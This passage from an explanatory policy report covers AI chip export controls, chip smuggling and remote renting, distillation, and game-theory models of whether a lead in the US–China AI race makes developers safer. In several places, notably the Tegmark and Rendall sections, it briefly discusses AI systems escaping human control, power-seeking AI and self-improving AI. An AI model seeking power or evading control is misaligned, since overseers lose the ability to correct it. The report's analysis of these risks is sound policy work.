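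Neither measurement exactly matches the lead Anthropic describes. Epoch's figure depends on which models developers choose to publish. Anthropic notes that Chinese companies have started keeping their best models private, so China's strongest model may be closer to the frontier than its strongest open-weight one. The Institute's figure covers only cyber skills, and a country could be further behind or closer in other areas.

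Even the low end of Anthropic's target is three times Epoch's figure. The paper doesn't explain how it converts compute into months, but a rough calculation suggests the target is reasonable. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. A developer with one-eleventh of the compute would have to wait for costs to fall elevenfold, which would take about 21 months.

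By the same arithmetic, a four-month lag corresponds to a compute gap of only about 1.6 times. Anthropic thinks smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation make up most of the difference. But a country's total compute is also a poor guide to how much goes into its best model, since American chips are split among several competing developers and also serve hundreds of millions of users. A Chinese company can stay close by concentrating its chips on one large training run. If this explains much of the difference, closing every loophole would add less to the lead than Anthropic hopes.

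### How chips and models leak

Amodei expected some smuggling despite export controls, but argued that they could still prevent a company from getting a million chips, because purchases worth tens of billions of dollars are hard to hide. He told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had just surprised many Americans, probably had about 50,000 chips of various kinds, reportedly including around 10,000 H100s. The H100s must have reached it through smugglers or foreign shell companies.

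Some of the smuggling is already on a large scale. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At the highest prices Amodei implied, this one alleged scheme would have involved about 25,000 chips, or half of DeepSeek's supposed total.

Enforcement has also been slow. American agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, for suspected smuggling. According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues cite, the Commerce Department handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts what companies may receive, until November 2026.

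Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries instead of smuggling them. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. This was legal because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The opportunity had been growing as the region added data centres. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

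The Commerce Department moved to close this loophole on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies from China or certain other restricted countries. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share computing work count together towards this limit. A company could still rent smaller groups of chips in unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to train a frontier model on them because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

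The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them for this purpose, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the supplier must assume it needs a licence. The rule's effect will depend largely on how many licences the department grants, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't explain how officials will decide. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos if the companies submit certain information.

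Rented chips are in some ways less dangerous than smuggled ones. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a government can cut off remote access immediately, while a company that owns chips can keep using them to train new models. He still wanted to stop large-scale renting eventually, because a company that lost access would keep the models it had already trained.

It is often hard to tell which route a developer used. A study reported by the Indian Express found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggested the models were trained on Blackwell chips. But those patterns would look the same whether the chips were in a warehouse in China or a data centre in Malaysia.

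Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is another way around chip controls. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. All three companies sell access to their models and have an interest in stopping competitors from copying them, but some of the evidence comes from China. Anthropic cites a state-owned news outlet that called distillation a "back door" for Chinese developers, and a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut.

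None of this shows how much of China's progress depends on distillation, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how far behind Chinese models would be without it. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal and to help American companies share information about suspicious accounts. In 2025, Amodei was less hopeful of a complete solution. He thought companies might learn to detect a copied model from its mannerisms but expected an ongoing contest, as in the rest of cybersecurity.

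Theft of a model's weights would hurt the coalition more than distillation, because a single theft could erase a two-year lead until the next generation of models arrived. Chip controls do nothing to prevent such theft. The abandoned AI Diffusion Framework included export controls on weights, but the November rule formally repealed the whole framework. Export controls wouldn't stop a spy anyway, so protection depends mainly on the developers' own security.

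### Whether more members means more leaks

A coalition can usually tighten its controls by adding a country that makes chips or chipmaking tools. The Netherlands is the clearest example, because ASML can keep Chinese plants running whether or not the Dutch government belongs to a coalition. Adding a country that mainly hosts data centres is riskier, because someone needs to check the customers at every new site.

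Singapore's case shows that membership guarantees little. The day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Commerce Department listed it with Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Exports of most advanced AI chips to Singapore now require a licence, although American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Exports of most such chips to the United Arab Emirates, another signatory, also require licences, but American officials review applications with a presumption of approval.

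Chips would still reach these countries if a coalition left them out, and membership might at least make inspections easier to arrange. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help investigators find missing chips. A coalition could make this kind of disclosure a condition of joining, but the texts that governments have signed so far do not.

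Technology also reaches rivals through companies in the coalition's most trusted members. Supermicro is American, and the suppliers in Moolenaar's account of Huawei's chip were Taiwanese and Korean. The largest potential transfer was legal. Washington approved 879,000 chips for China, close to the million that Amodei thought export controls could keep out, although these were not the newest models. A coalition that depends on American controls is therefore vulnerable to changes in US policy as well as to smuggling in Singapore.

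### China's own chip industry

Export controls may also encourage China to build the industry the coalition wants to hold back. Nvidia argues that when it sells fewer chips in China, Huawei gets more customers. Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reported that Trump gave a similar reason for allowing H200 sales, saying they would reduce demand for Chinese chips and help American companies stay ahead.

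Amodei accepts part of this argument. He told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period for AI to be between 2026 and 2030, so a Chinese chip industry that matured in the late 2030s would be almost irrelevant. Anthropic adds that Beijing was spending heavily on chips before the controls began, through the Made in China 2025 plan and a national investment fund. The controls therefore cannot have caused the whole effort, though they may well have made it more urgent.

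The H200s stuck in Hong Kong weaken Trump's version of the argument, because selling American chips cannot reduce demand for Huawei's if Beijing refuses to let most of them in. Nvidia could still be right about the original controls, however. Beijing may be so determined to replace American chips because Washington has shown that it can cut them off. If so, the controls have already done some damage that renewed sales would not undo.

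Besides demand, Huawei needs factories that can make enough good chips, and controls on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory make those chips harder to produce. A ban on chips alone would give Huawei a protected market, so the reply to Nvidia is much stronger when equipment controls hold too. The Dutch and Japanese maintenance contracts are therefore more important than they might seem.

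In 2025 Moolenaar proposed a compromise that would let American companies sell China chips slightly better than the best it could make in quantity, with the limit rising as Chinese manufacturers improved. Huawei would always face a stronger competitor, and China would still be some way behind the frontier. The rule would need a reliable estimate of Chinese production, but Beijing would have a reason to exaggerate how much it could make. Beijing could also refuse the chips, as it has with most of the H200s.

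Whether the controls do more good than harm for the coalition depends heavily on Amodei's timetable. If the decisive advances in AI come before 2030, pushing China to build its own chip industry may do the coalition very little harm. But if they come in the late 2030s, the controls could by then have helped create a competitor that no longer needs anything from the Netherlands, Taiwan or the United States.

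## Does a larger lead make the leader more careful?

Safety work takes time, and a developer in a close race risks losing if it takes that time. Suppose a company needs three months to test a new model and fix the problems it finds. If its nearest rival is two months behind, the rival will catch up a month before the company finishes. With a one-year lead, the company would finish with nine months to spare. This is why Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to have a comfortable lead, so that they could slow down at the most dangerous moment.

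The argument depends on two assumptions, that the leader would spend its spare months on safety and that the rival would carry on much as before. Several researchers have examined both with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. Their models use invented units, so they can't be used to estimate how many months would be enough, but they are useful for finding out what else must be true for the argument to work.

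### A race in which a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest mathematical version of the argument. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability, *c*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

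A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, or how much each team minds losing. When enmity is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

When all teams know each other's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then roughly *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff from accepting defeat is *s*(1 − *e*), so it accepts defeat as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

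The formula supports Aschenbrenner's argument, since a leader with twice the lead can be twice as careful, up to the maximum. But enmity matters just as much as the lead, so a policy that doubles both will leave the leader exactly as careful as before.

The same trade-off applies to reducing the number of competitors. The figures in the table below are illustrative. They use the formula from Armstrong and colleagues but do not come from their paper. They assume that every capability between 0 and 0.5 is equally likely. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best two is 0.5/(*n* + 1), and the chance of disaster is 1 − (gap/*e*).

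| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Average lead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 78% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 83% |

By one calculation, merging five teams into two doubles the average lead and cuts the chance of disaster from 83% to 67%. If the merger also makes the remaining teams twice as afraid of losing, the whole benefit disappears. A smaller increase in fear removes only part of it. The calculation assumes that merged teams gain no capability from pooling their chips and researchers, although that gain is one of the main reasons to merge.

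Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology and merging into joint projects. The coalition would do some of this among its members but do the opposite with China. Their mathematical model can't show whether hostility is actually rising as a result.

A coalition whose companies remain separate faces another difficulty. The lead in the formula is over the nearest competitor, which may be another company in the same country. The model gives every team the same enmity, but it is easy to extend to teams with different enmities. Suppose a Chinese developer is 0.4 behind the leader and has an enmity of 1, which would allow the leader a safety level of 0.4. An American competitor that is only 0.05 behind but minds losing much less, with an enmity of 0.2, would allow a safety level of just 0.25.

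In this example, the American competitor limits how careful the leader can be, so pushing the Chinese developer further back would not make the leader any more careful. A coalition could therefore have a long lead over China while its own companies continued to cut corners to compete with one another.

### When the side behind gambles

A bigger lead could also make the rival more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper labelled preliminary, models a race between two states over a technology that gives the winner a military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and a chance of moving up a level each round. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3, it can deploy without risk of disaster.

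The winner receives 0 and the loser −*e*, but both receive −1 if either causes a disaster. Losing is therefore always better than a disaster, but a state may accept some chance of disaster to avoid losing. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Level runners have a good chance of winning without cheating, a runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is somewhat behind can win only by cheating.

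In a simplified version of the decision, the state that is behind is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, there is a 50% chance that the attempt ends the race, through either victory or disaster. Deploying is worthwhile if the risk of disaster is below the enmity multiplied by the chance that the attempt ends the race. That limit is 30% with an enmity of 0.6 and 15% with an enmity of 0.3.

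The full model has a similar pattern under a range of conditions. When enmity is high and the follower's inferior technology works fairly well, a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie. When the follower is less hostile or less capable, it waits, and a gap is safer than a tie. When enmity is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe.

The effect of export controls on safety therefore depends on how capable they leave the rival. Controls might persuade China to give up if they left it no realistic chance of winning, but they could make a disaster more likely if they left it somewhat behind with systems good enough to gamble on. China is probably only several months behind now, so it seems unlikely to give up.

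A reckless follower can also make the leader less careful. The leader may deploy early to end the race before its rival causes a disaster, which is the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted a lead to achieve. Stafford and colleagues think it may be better to reduce enmity between great powers, or to persuade both sides not to deploy the most dangerous technology, than to deliberately widen or close the gap between them.

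In their model, sharing safety research can also make a disaster more likely. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful technology at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above that level, the state that is behind may be willing to wait. Reducing the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because the state that is behind would have more reason to deploy. Larger improvements are safer to share because they reduce the danger by more than the extra deployment adds.

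A more recent model, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), gives two states a simpler choice between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. A state that races is more likely to win, but its victory carries a 15% risk of disaster, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, and its AI will be safe. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth less, depending on how much of the benefit the winner keeps. In a disaster, both sides suffer a loss of *C*, which can be greater than the value of winning.

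The next table applies their formulas to a case in which the winner keeps everything, a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good, and uncertainty about who will win is at the lower of the two levels they chart.

| | States are level | One state is well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | 50% | 88% |
| Stable outcome | Both pause, or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
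| Leader's chance of winning in that outcome | 50% | 62% |
| Chance of disaster | 0% if both pause, 15% if both race | About 6% |

The lead makes the leader more careful here. The leader is so likely to win that it would rather pause, even if the follower continues. But the follower takes advantage of the pause, and its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. All of the remaining danger comes from the possibility that the follower wins.

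Whether the lead is an improvement depends on what would have happened without it. It cuts the chance of disaster by more than half compared with a race between equals, but it introduces a danger that both sides could have avoided with a mutual pause. Aschenbrenner considered it fanciful to expect a safety treaty before the United States had clearly won. If he was right, the realistic alternative was a race and the lead looks much better, but if a treaty between equals was possible, seeking the lead made matters worse.

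The follower would pause too if both sides considered a disaster about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, which could make a mutual pause more likely. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new government institutes. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

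### When everyone suffers from a disaster

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a terrible danger to both sides might not make them more careful. He considers two equally capable players deciding when to deploy an AGI worth *V*. The first to deploy pays a cost, *I*, and has a probability π of getting a safe system. If the system is unsafe, both players suffer a loss, *D*. The second player may receive a share of *V*, but Tan expects it to be close to zero.

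Each player deploys as soon as being first is better than being second. A player in second place suffers just as much from a disaster, so *D* does not affect this choice. Suppose the cost of deployment is 1, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. A player will then deploy once AGI is worth more than 1.25, however bad a disaster would be. But deploying brings an expected loss until AGI is worth 2.5 if a disaster causes a loss of 5, or 3.75 if it causes a loss of 10. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and this break-even value the "suicide region".

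Players have more reason to hurry when they trust their own methods more than their rival's. If a player believes its own system is 80% safe but its rival's would be only 70% safe, and a disaster is worth −5, it will deploy once AGI is worth about 0.63. Anyone who supports the coalition because its developers are more careful than China's has this extra reason to rush. Going first could reduce the danger if the player's system really is safer and the rival would otherwise deploy. But both sides can believe their own system is safer, and at least one of them must be wrong.

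Neither of Tan's players is ahead, however, and each expects the other to deploy if it doesn't. A leader with a secure one-year advantage could instead wait and deploy a safer system. If a year's work raised the chance of a safe system from 80% to 90%, waiting would halve the chance of disaster. The size of the disaster would then matter a great deal to the leader's decision. Tan's result is therefore a stronger argument against a close race than against having a lead.

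Tan also shows that sharing the prize would reduce the pressure to deploy. With a disaster cost of 5, the suicide region in the example disappears if the loser gets a third of AGI's value. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the peaceful benefits with China would therefore slow the race only if China believed it before anyone had won.

### Racing ahead and then waiting

Real competitors can speed up or slow down as they see what the others do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this with two companies, and they think the model may also apply to the United States and China. They were responding to Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

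At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (an all-out race). Safety research advances at a constant speed between these two. There is no risk of disaster while the most capable model is at or below the level that safety research can handle. The risk generally rises the further the model is above that level. A company's profits increase with its own capability and decrease with its rival's, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. The companies don't care about harm to anyone else.

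In the more cautious equilibrium, the trailing company always races. The leader may race until it is a chosen distance above the safety level, then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. If safety research catches up first, the leader advances at the pace of that research while the rival closes the gap. Once the companies are level and safety research has caught up, both advance at the pace of that research.

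This is close to what Aschenbrenner had in mind, since the leader uses its advantage to slow down. But by the end, it has used up its entire lead. That creates a problem for Amodei's entente strategy, in which the coalition also needs the lead to build military superiority and isolate its rival.

If safety research is too far behind capabilities, the leader races forever instead of pausing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth. Even if the leader pauses, its existing systems stay in use and remain dangerous until safety research catches up. A coalition that gained its lead by pushing capabilities far ahead of safety might no longer want to stop.

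The result also depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger with an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would give a company the same expected value as racing from a given safety level. In one of their examples, safety research advances at half of full speed. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, a permanent joint slowdown is not stable. Between 0.5 and 1, either joint racing or a joint slowdown can be stable. Above 1, the slowdown remains stable but permanent racing does not.

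In the middle range, the outcome can depend on what the companies expect of each other. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both would be better off if they slowed down together. But a leader that expects its rival to race forever gets 0.3448 from racing and 0.3396 from slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the leader racing. A lead lets the company slow down first, but it still needs some confidence that its rival will follow.

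In this model, greater danger makes the companies more cautious, whereas Tan found that it made no difference. The companies can reduce the risk by slowing down, and each may respond to the other's restraint. In Tan's model, holding back only lets a player's rival deploy first.

### What each side knows

A leader that wants to use its lead for safety needs to know roughly how large that lead is, but Armstrong and colleagues found that more information can be dangerous. In their model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If two teams learn that they are almost level, each can see how much it might gain by cutting safety slightly.

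*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that must trade safety for performance in a race to deploy a dangerous military technology, where a disaster affects all of them. When states learn one another's capabilities, those far apart in capability compete less, while those close together reduce safety drastically. Overall, the risk is lower when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive.

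Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are usually more dangerous when they are decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness is different from the size of the prize. Superintelligence could bring overwhelming military power even if being a month ahead had little effect on who got it. Aschenbrenner's claim about military advantage doesn't by itself show whether publishing capabilities would be safe.

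Secrecy creates a different danger when companies can respond to one another over time. Fudenberg and Koh considered a delay between building a model internally and releasing it. If two companies have agreed to advance at half speed, one that secretly races at full speed for six months gains a three-month lead before the other notices. At intermediate levels of risk, a joint slowdown can last only if the delay is short enough.

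One suggestion is that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal progress, so that rivals would find out sooner if a company sped up. The evaluators could report a model's capabilities without releasing its weights. A coalition could therefore protect its models from theft while giving China some evidence that it had slowed down. China would have to provide similar evidence, and both sides would need to trust the evaluators.

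### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader might also use its advantage to persuade the other side to stop. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary working paper, takes this idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons can receive help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plays an important part in providing that help.

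In the model, two states decide each round whether to fund AI research. Discoveries bring immediate benefits and may eventually lead to transformative AI. The first state to develop it gains a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Research can also cause failures that harm both states. The leading state can share some of its knowledge with the other.

Under the proposed deal, the follower stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the follower progresses but the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, they return to racing. The follower gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Both benefit from fewer failures, since only one state is doing new research.

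Sometimes a sharing deal between the leader and the follower holds only when the gap is moderate. In one example, it holds only when the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. A follower one discovery behind would rather try to overtake the leader, and if the follower is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear and stops sharing. This happens when the stakes of transformative AI are high and everyday AI discoveries are valuable enough that, without the deal, the follower would keep researching however far behind it fell.

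Large gaps work better in other cases. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If research failures are very harmful to everyone, even a leader that is far ahead may keep sharing to prevent the follower from causing them.

The timing of the offer matters in cases that need a moderate gap. Aschenbrenner's offer to China would come only after a clear American victory, when the United States may have no reason to honor it. Stafford and Trager see the same problem with regular cash payments, because the follower knows they will stop once it is too far behind to race. Shared knowledge keeps the follower able to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep honoring the deal.

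This plan is hard to combine with strict denial, because a coalition that kept every useful technology from China would have no deal to make. The leader still needs some advantage, or it would have nothing to offer. In the model, the danger falls because one state is doing new research instead of two, not because the leader becomes more careful, and the remaining state can still cause failures. Stafford and Trager think a deal would also reduce the pressure to cut corners, but their model doesn't include investment in safety.

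### The assumptions that decide the answer

Whether a larger lead makes the leader more careful depends largely on how it wants to use the extra time. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the only drawback of precautions is that they slow the leader down, so it takes as many as it can without losing the race. A real company could use the same months to release products or train a more capable model, and a government could use them to build weapons. A longer lead makes caution less likely to lose the race, but it doesn't make these alternatives less attractive. A model can't show which use a leader will choose, so what leading companies have done with their leads is important evidence.

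The effect of a lead also depends on how long the leader expects it to last. A government confident of staying ahead can wait for better safety research, but one that expects its rival to catch up may feel that it has to use its advantage soon. Stafford and colleagues warn that countries with a temporary advantage will have a reason to take greater risks in the short term. The coalition could be in this position if China looked likely to catch up in chipmaking before the decisive advances in AI arrived.

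The rival's response can reverse the effect of a larger lead, even if the leader has good intentions. More time helps if the rival gives up, or slows down when the leader does. It helps much less if the rival grows more hostile as the lead grows, or remains just capable enough to gamble. Policymakers would need to know what China fears and what it can do, as well as how many months separate the two sides' models.

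The race may also continue after someone wins. Roussel and colleagues assume that it ends, but acknowledge that the losing state might carry on and build its own superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expected that a victorious United States could get China to accept safety rules. Otherwise, the leader's extra months of testing would prevent accidents with its own systems, but not with a Chinese system built a year later.

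## Does seeking the lead provoke a race?

China's reaction could decide whether a larger lead makes anyone safer. Supporters of the coalition expect China to compete whatever the democracies do, so they think pulling ahead has little downside. Critics expect the attempt to turn a fairly loose rivalry into an all-out race.

### The security dilemma

The critics fear what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the second state responds in kind. Suppose a country builds missiles because it fears an attack. Its neighbour can't tell whether the missiles are for defence, so it builds some too, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both have spent money and ended up in more danger, although neither wanted a war.

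The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. AI meets the second condition, because a data centre can train a model to repair software flaws or to exploit them, and a satellite photograph won't show which. Amodei's 2024 plan also gave China little reason to assume the best, since it openly proposed that the coalition use AI to build military superiority.

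The idea applies only if fear drives the rival. If China wanted to dominate AI no matter what the United States did, American restraint wouldn't calm it and might let it get ahead. Much of the disagreement over the coalition is therefore about what China wants.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark published *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, the same month as Amodei's essay on the entente strategy. His argument has four steps:

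1. Amodei wants the coalition to scale up quickly, which Tegmark takes to mean racing to build AGI.
2. If the West does this, China will almost certainly do the same.
3. Each side will cut corners on safety to try to win.
4. One side will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. That side will lose control of it, and the other will suffer too.

Tegmark calls the AI race a "suicide race" because both sides lose heavily as soon as either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

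The argument rests on the last step's premise that AGI will arrive before a way to control it. If control came first, winning would be worth something, and the coalition would face the usual trade-off between speed and risk. Tegmark supported the premise by pointing out that AGI was now forecast to arrive much sooner, while research on controlling it had progressed more slowly than many expected. The leading companies were spending far less on control than on capability. He thought most of their safety work taught models not to say bad things rather than not to want them. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that a company claiming to have a secret plan would be lying, because it would have reason to share a real one: even if it lost the race, it would be better off if the winner could control its AGI.

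This is an expert's judgement about the state of a field, and it could be wrong. The second step has even less support, because Tegmark considered China's response virtually guaranteed but gave no evidence about Chinese policy.

His alternative was to develop "tool AI" at full speed, meaning controllable systems built for particular goals, such as driving cars or designing drugs. Each country would set national safety standards for its own protection, much as it does for medicines and aircraft. Before deploying an AGI system, developers would have to show with numbers that it was safe, just as makers of jet engines must show a failure rate below 0.0001% an hour. Once the United States and China each had such rules, they would share an interest in pressing other countries to adopt them.

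Tegmark thinks neither government would be waiting as a favour to the other, so the plan needs less trust than a treaty. But both would have to accept that AGI is uncontrollable for now. A government that thought its own engineers could control it would see no reason to wait.

### The case for competing anyway

Supporters of the entente strategy reply that China will compete regardless. Anthropic points out that Beijing was investing heavily in chips before the United States restricted them. Even *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critique of Amodei's views on China, accepts that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues.

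Supporters of seeking the lead argue that if a race is coming anyway, a close one is the most dangerous kind. Aschenbrenner wanted a comfortable lead for this reason. In some game-theory models, however, a competitor that is somewhat behind may take bigger risks than one that is level with its rival.

Tegmark noted that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with him that AI could escape human control, and differ mainly in expecting to avoid it. For a lead to help them avoid it, the lead has to last longer than the remaining safety work. If researchers need ten more years to learn how to control AGI, a one-year lead only postpones the choice that the leader was trying to avoid.

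People also disagree about which disaster is worse or more likely. One reader of Tegmark's essay suggested that this was the main source of the disagreement, because people who worry most about loss of control tend to think permanent authoritarian rule is much less likely, while Amodei probably thinks the opposite. Someone with Amodei's fears could accept all of Tegmark's argument about risk and still prefer to race.

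Bauschard thinks supporters have asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than they have demonstrated it. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also affect who wins wars. If AI became powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

### Three dangers of racing

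In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three ways a race could end badly for the country that started it. The simplest is that the country could lose. At most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States.

A race could also lead to war. During the Cold War, each superpower could roughly count the other's missiles. AI is much harder to count, and tests measure it imprecisely, so two governments might each conclude that it was the stronger one. One might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. Military AI would leave leaders less time to decide, and a country that was falling behind might be tempted to automate the launch of its nuclear weapons. Taiwan already divides the United States and China, and its chip factories add to the danger.

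Rendall and colleagues doubt whether a government would attack a rival to stop it from reaching superintelligence first, because many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like a research programme. They think a government might take that risk, though, if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

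In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. The more decisive the advantage from winning, the more reason the other side has to sabotage the project or strike the data centres before it succeeds. If the advantage would be modest, war is less likely, but the benefit is also less likely to justify racing. Katzke and Futerman also worry that, after an American victory, a monopoly on superintelligence could help someone take power inside the United States.

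The third danger is loss of control, which Rendall and colleagues consider potentially far worse than the others. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race would leave less time to prevent this and draw money and people away from safety research. It would also encourage secrecy, making it harder for the two countries to cooperate on the problem. If several projects disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone.

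Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner's plan relies on several doubtful assumptions. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. The United States would then have to persuade or force China to accept its safety rules without sacrificing too much. The United States would also have to want safety rules, though the Trump administration has talked much more about dominance than about whether superintelligence would do what people wanted.

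### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's official statements emphasise cooperation and access to AI. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He later proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy, including more than 70% uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027.

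American leaders talk about winning far more openly than Chinese leaders do. Rendall and colleagues quote a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Donald Trump says that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the US created and promoted nearly all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from it.

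Official statements are weak evidence, however. A country that is behind stands to gain the most from shared technology, so it has good reasons to call for openness. *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (张, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, praises open cooperation but adds that China will not leave others in control of crucial technologies. Beijing's limits on Nvidia chip imports suggest that it is serious about this.

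Some Chinese companies have ambitions similar to those of their American competitors. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, went further in September 2025 and described artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Earlier that year, Alibaba had promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. But it is hard to infer much about motives from this spending, because the same data centres can train a frontier model or run a shopping assistant.

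Rendall and colleagues also point out that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons development. This argument is weaker now that, by Anthropic's account, Chinese developers have begun keeping their best models private, although they may be doing so for ordinary commercial reasons. Outsiders would also find it hard to detect a secret state programme.

On balance, China seems to want an AI industry that is competitive and doesn't depend on the United States. There is little public evidence of a government crash programme to reach superintelligence first. That makes Tegmark's warning more serious, because the United States could still provoke such a programme. But the United States still needs to compete. Even without a crash programme, Chinese companies are only months behind and could catch up if the American industry slowed down.

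### What happened in 43 simulated races

Simulation games let people act out how China might react to a coalition. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise. Three of the researchers ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players.

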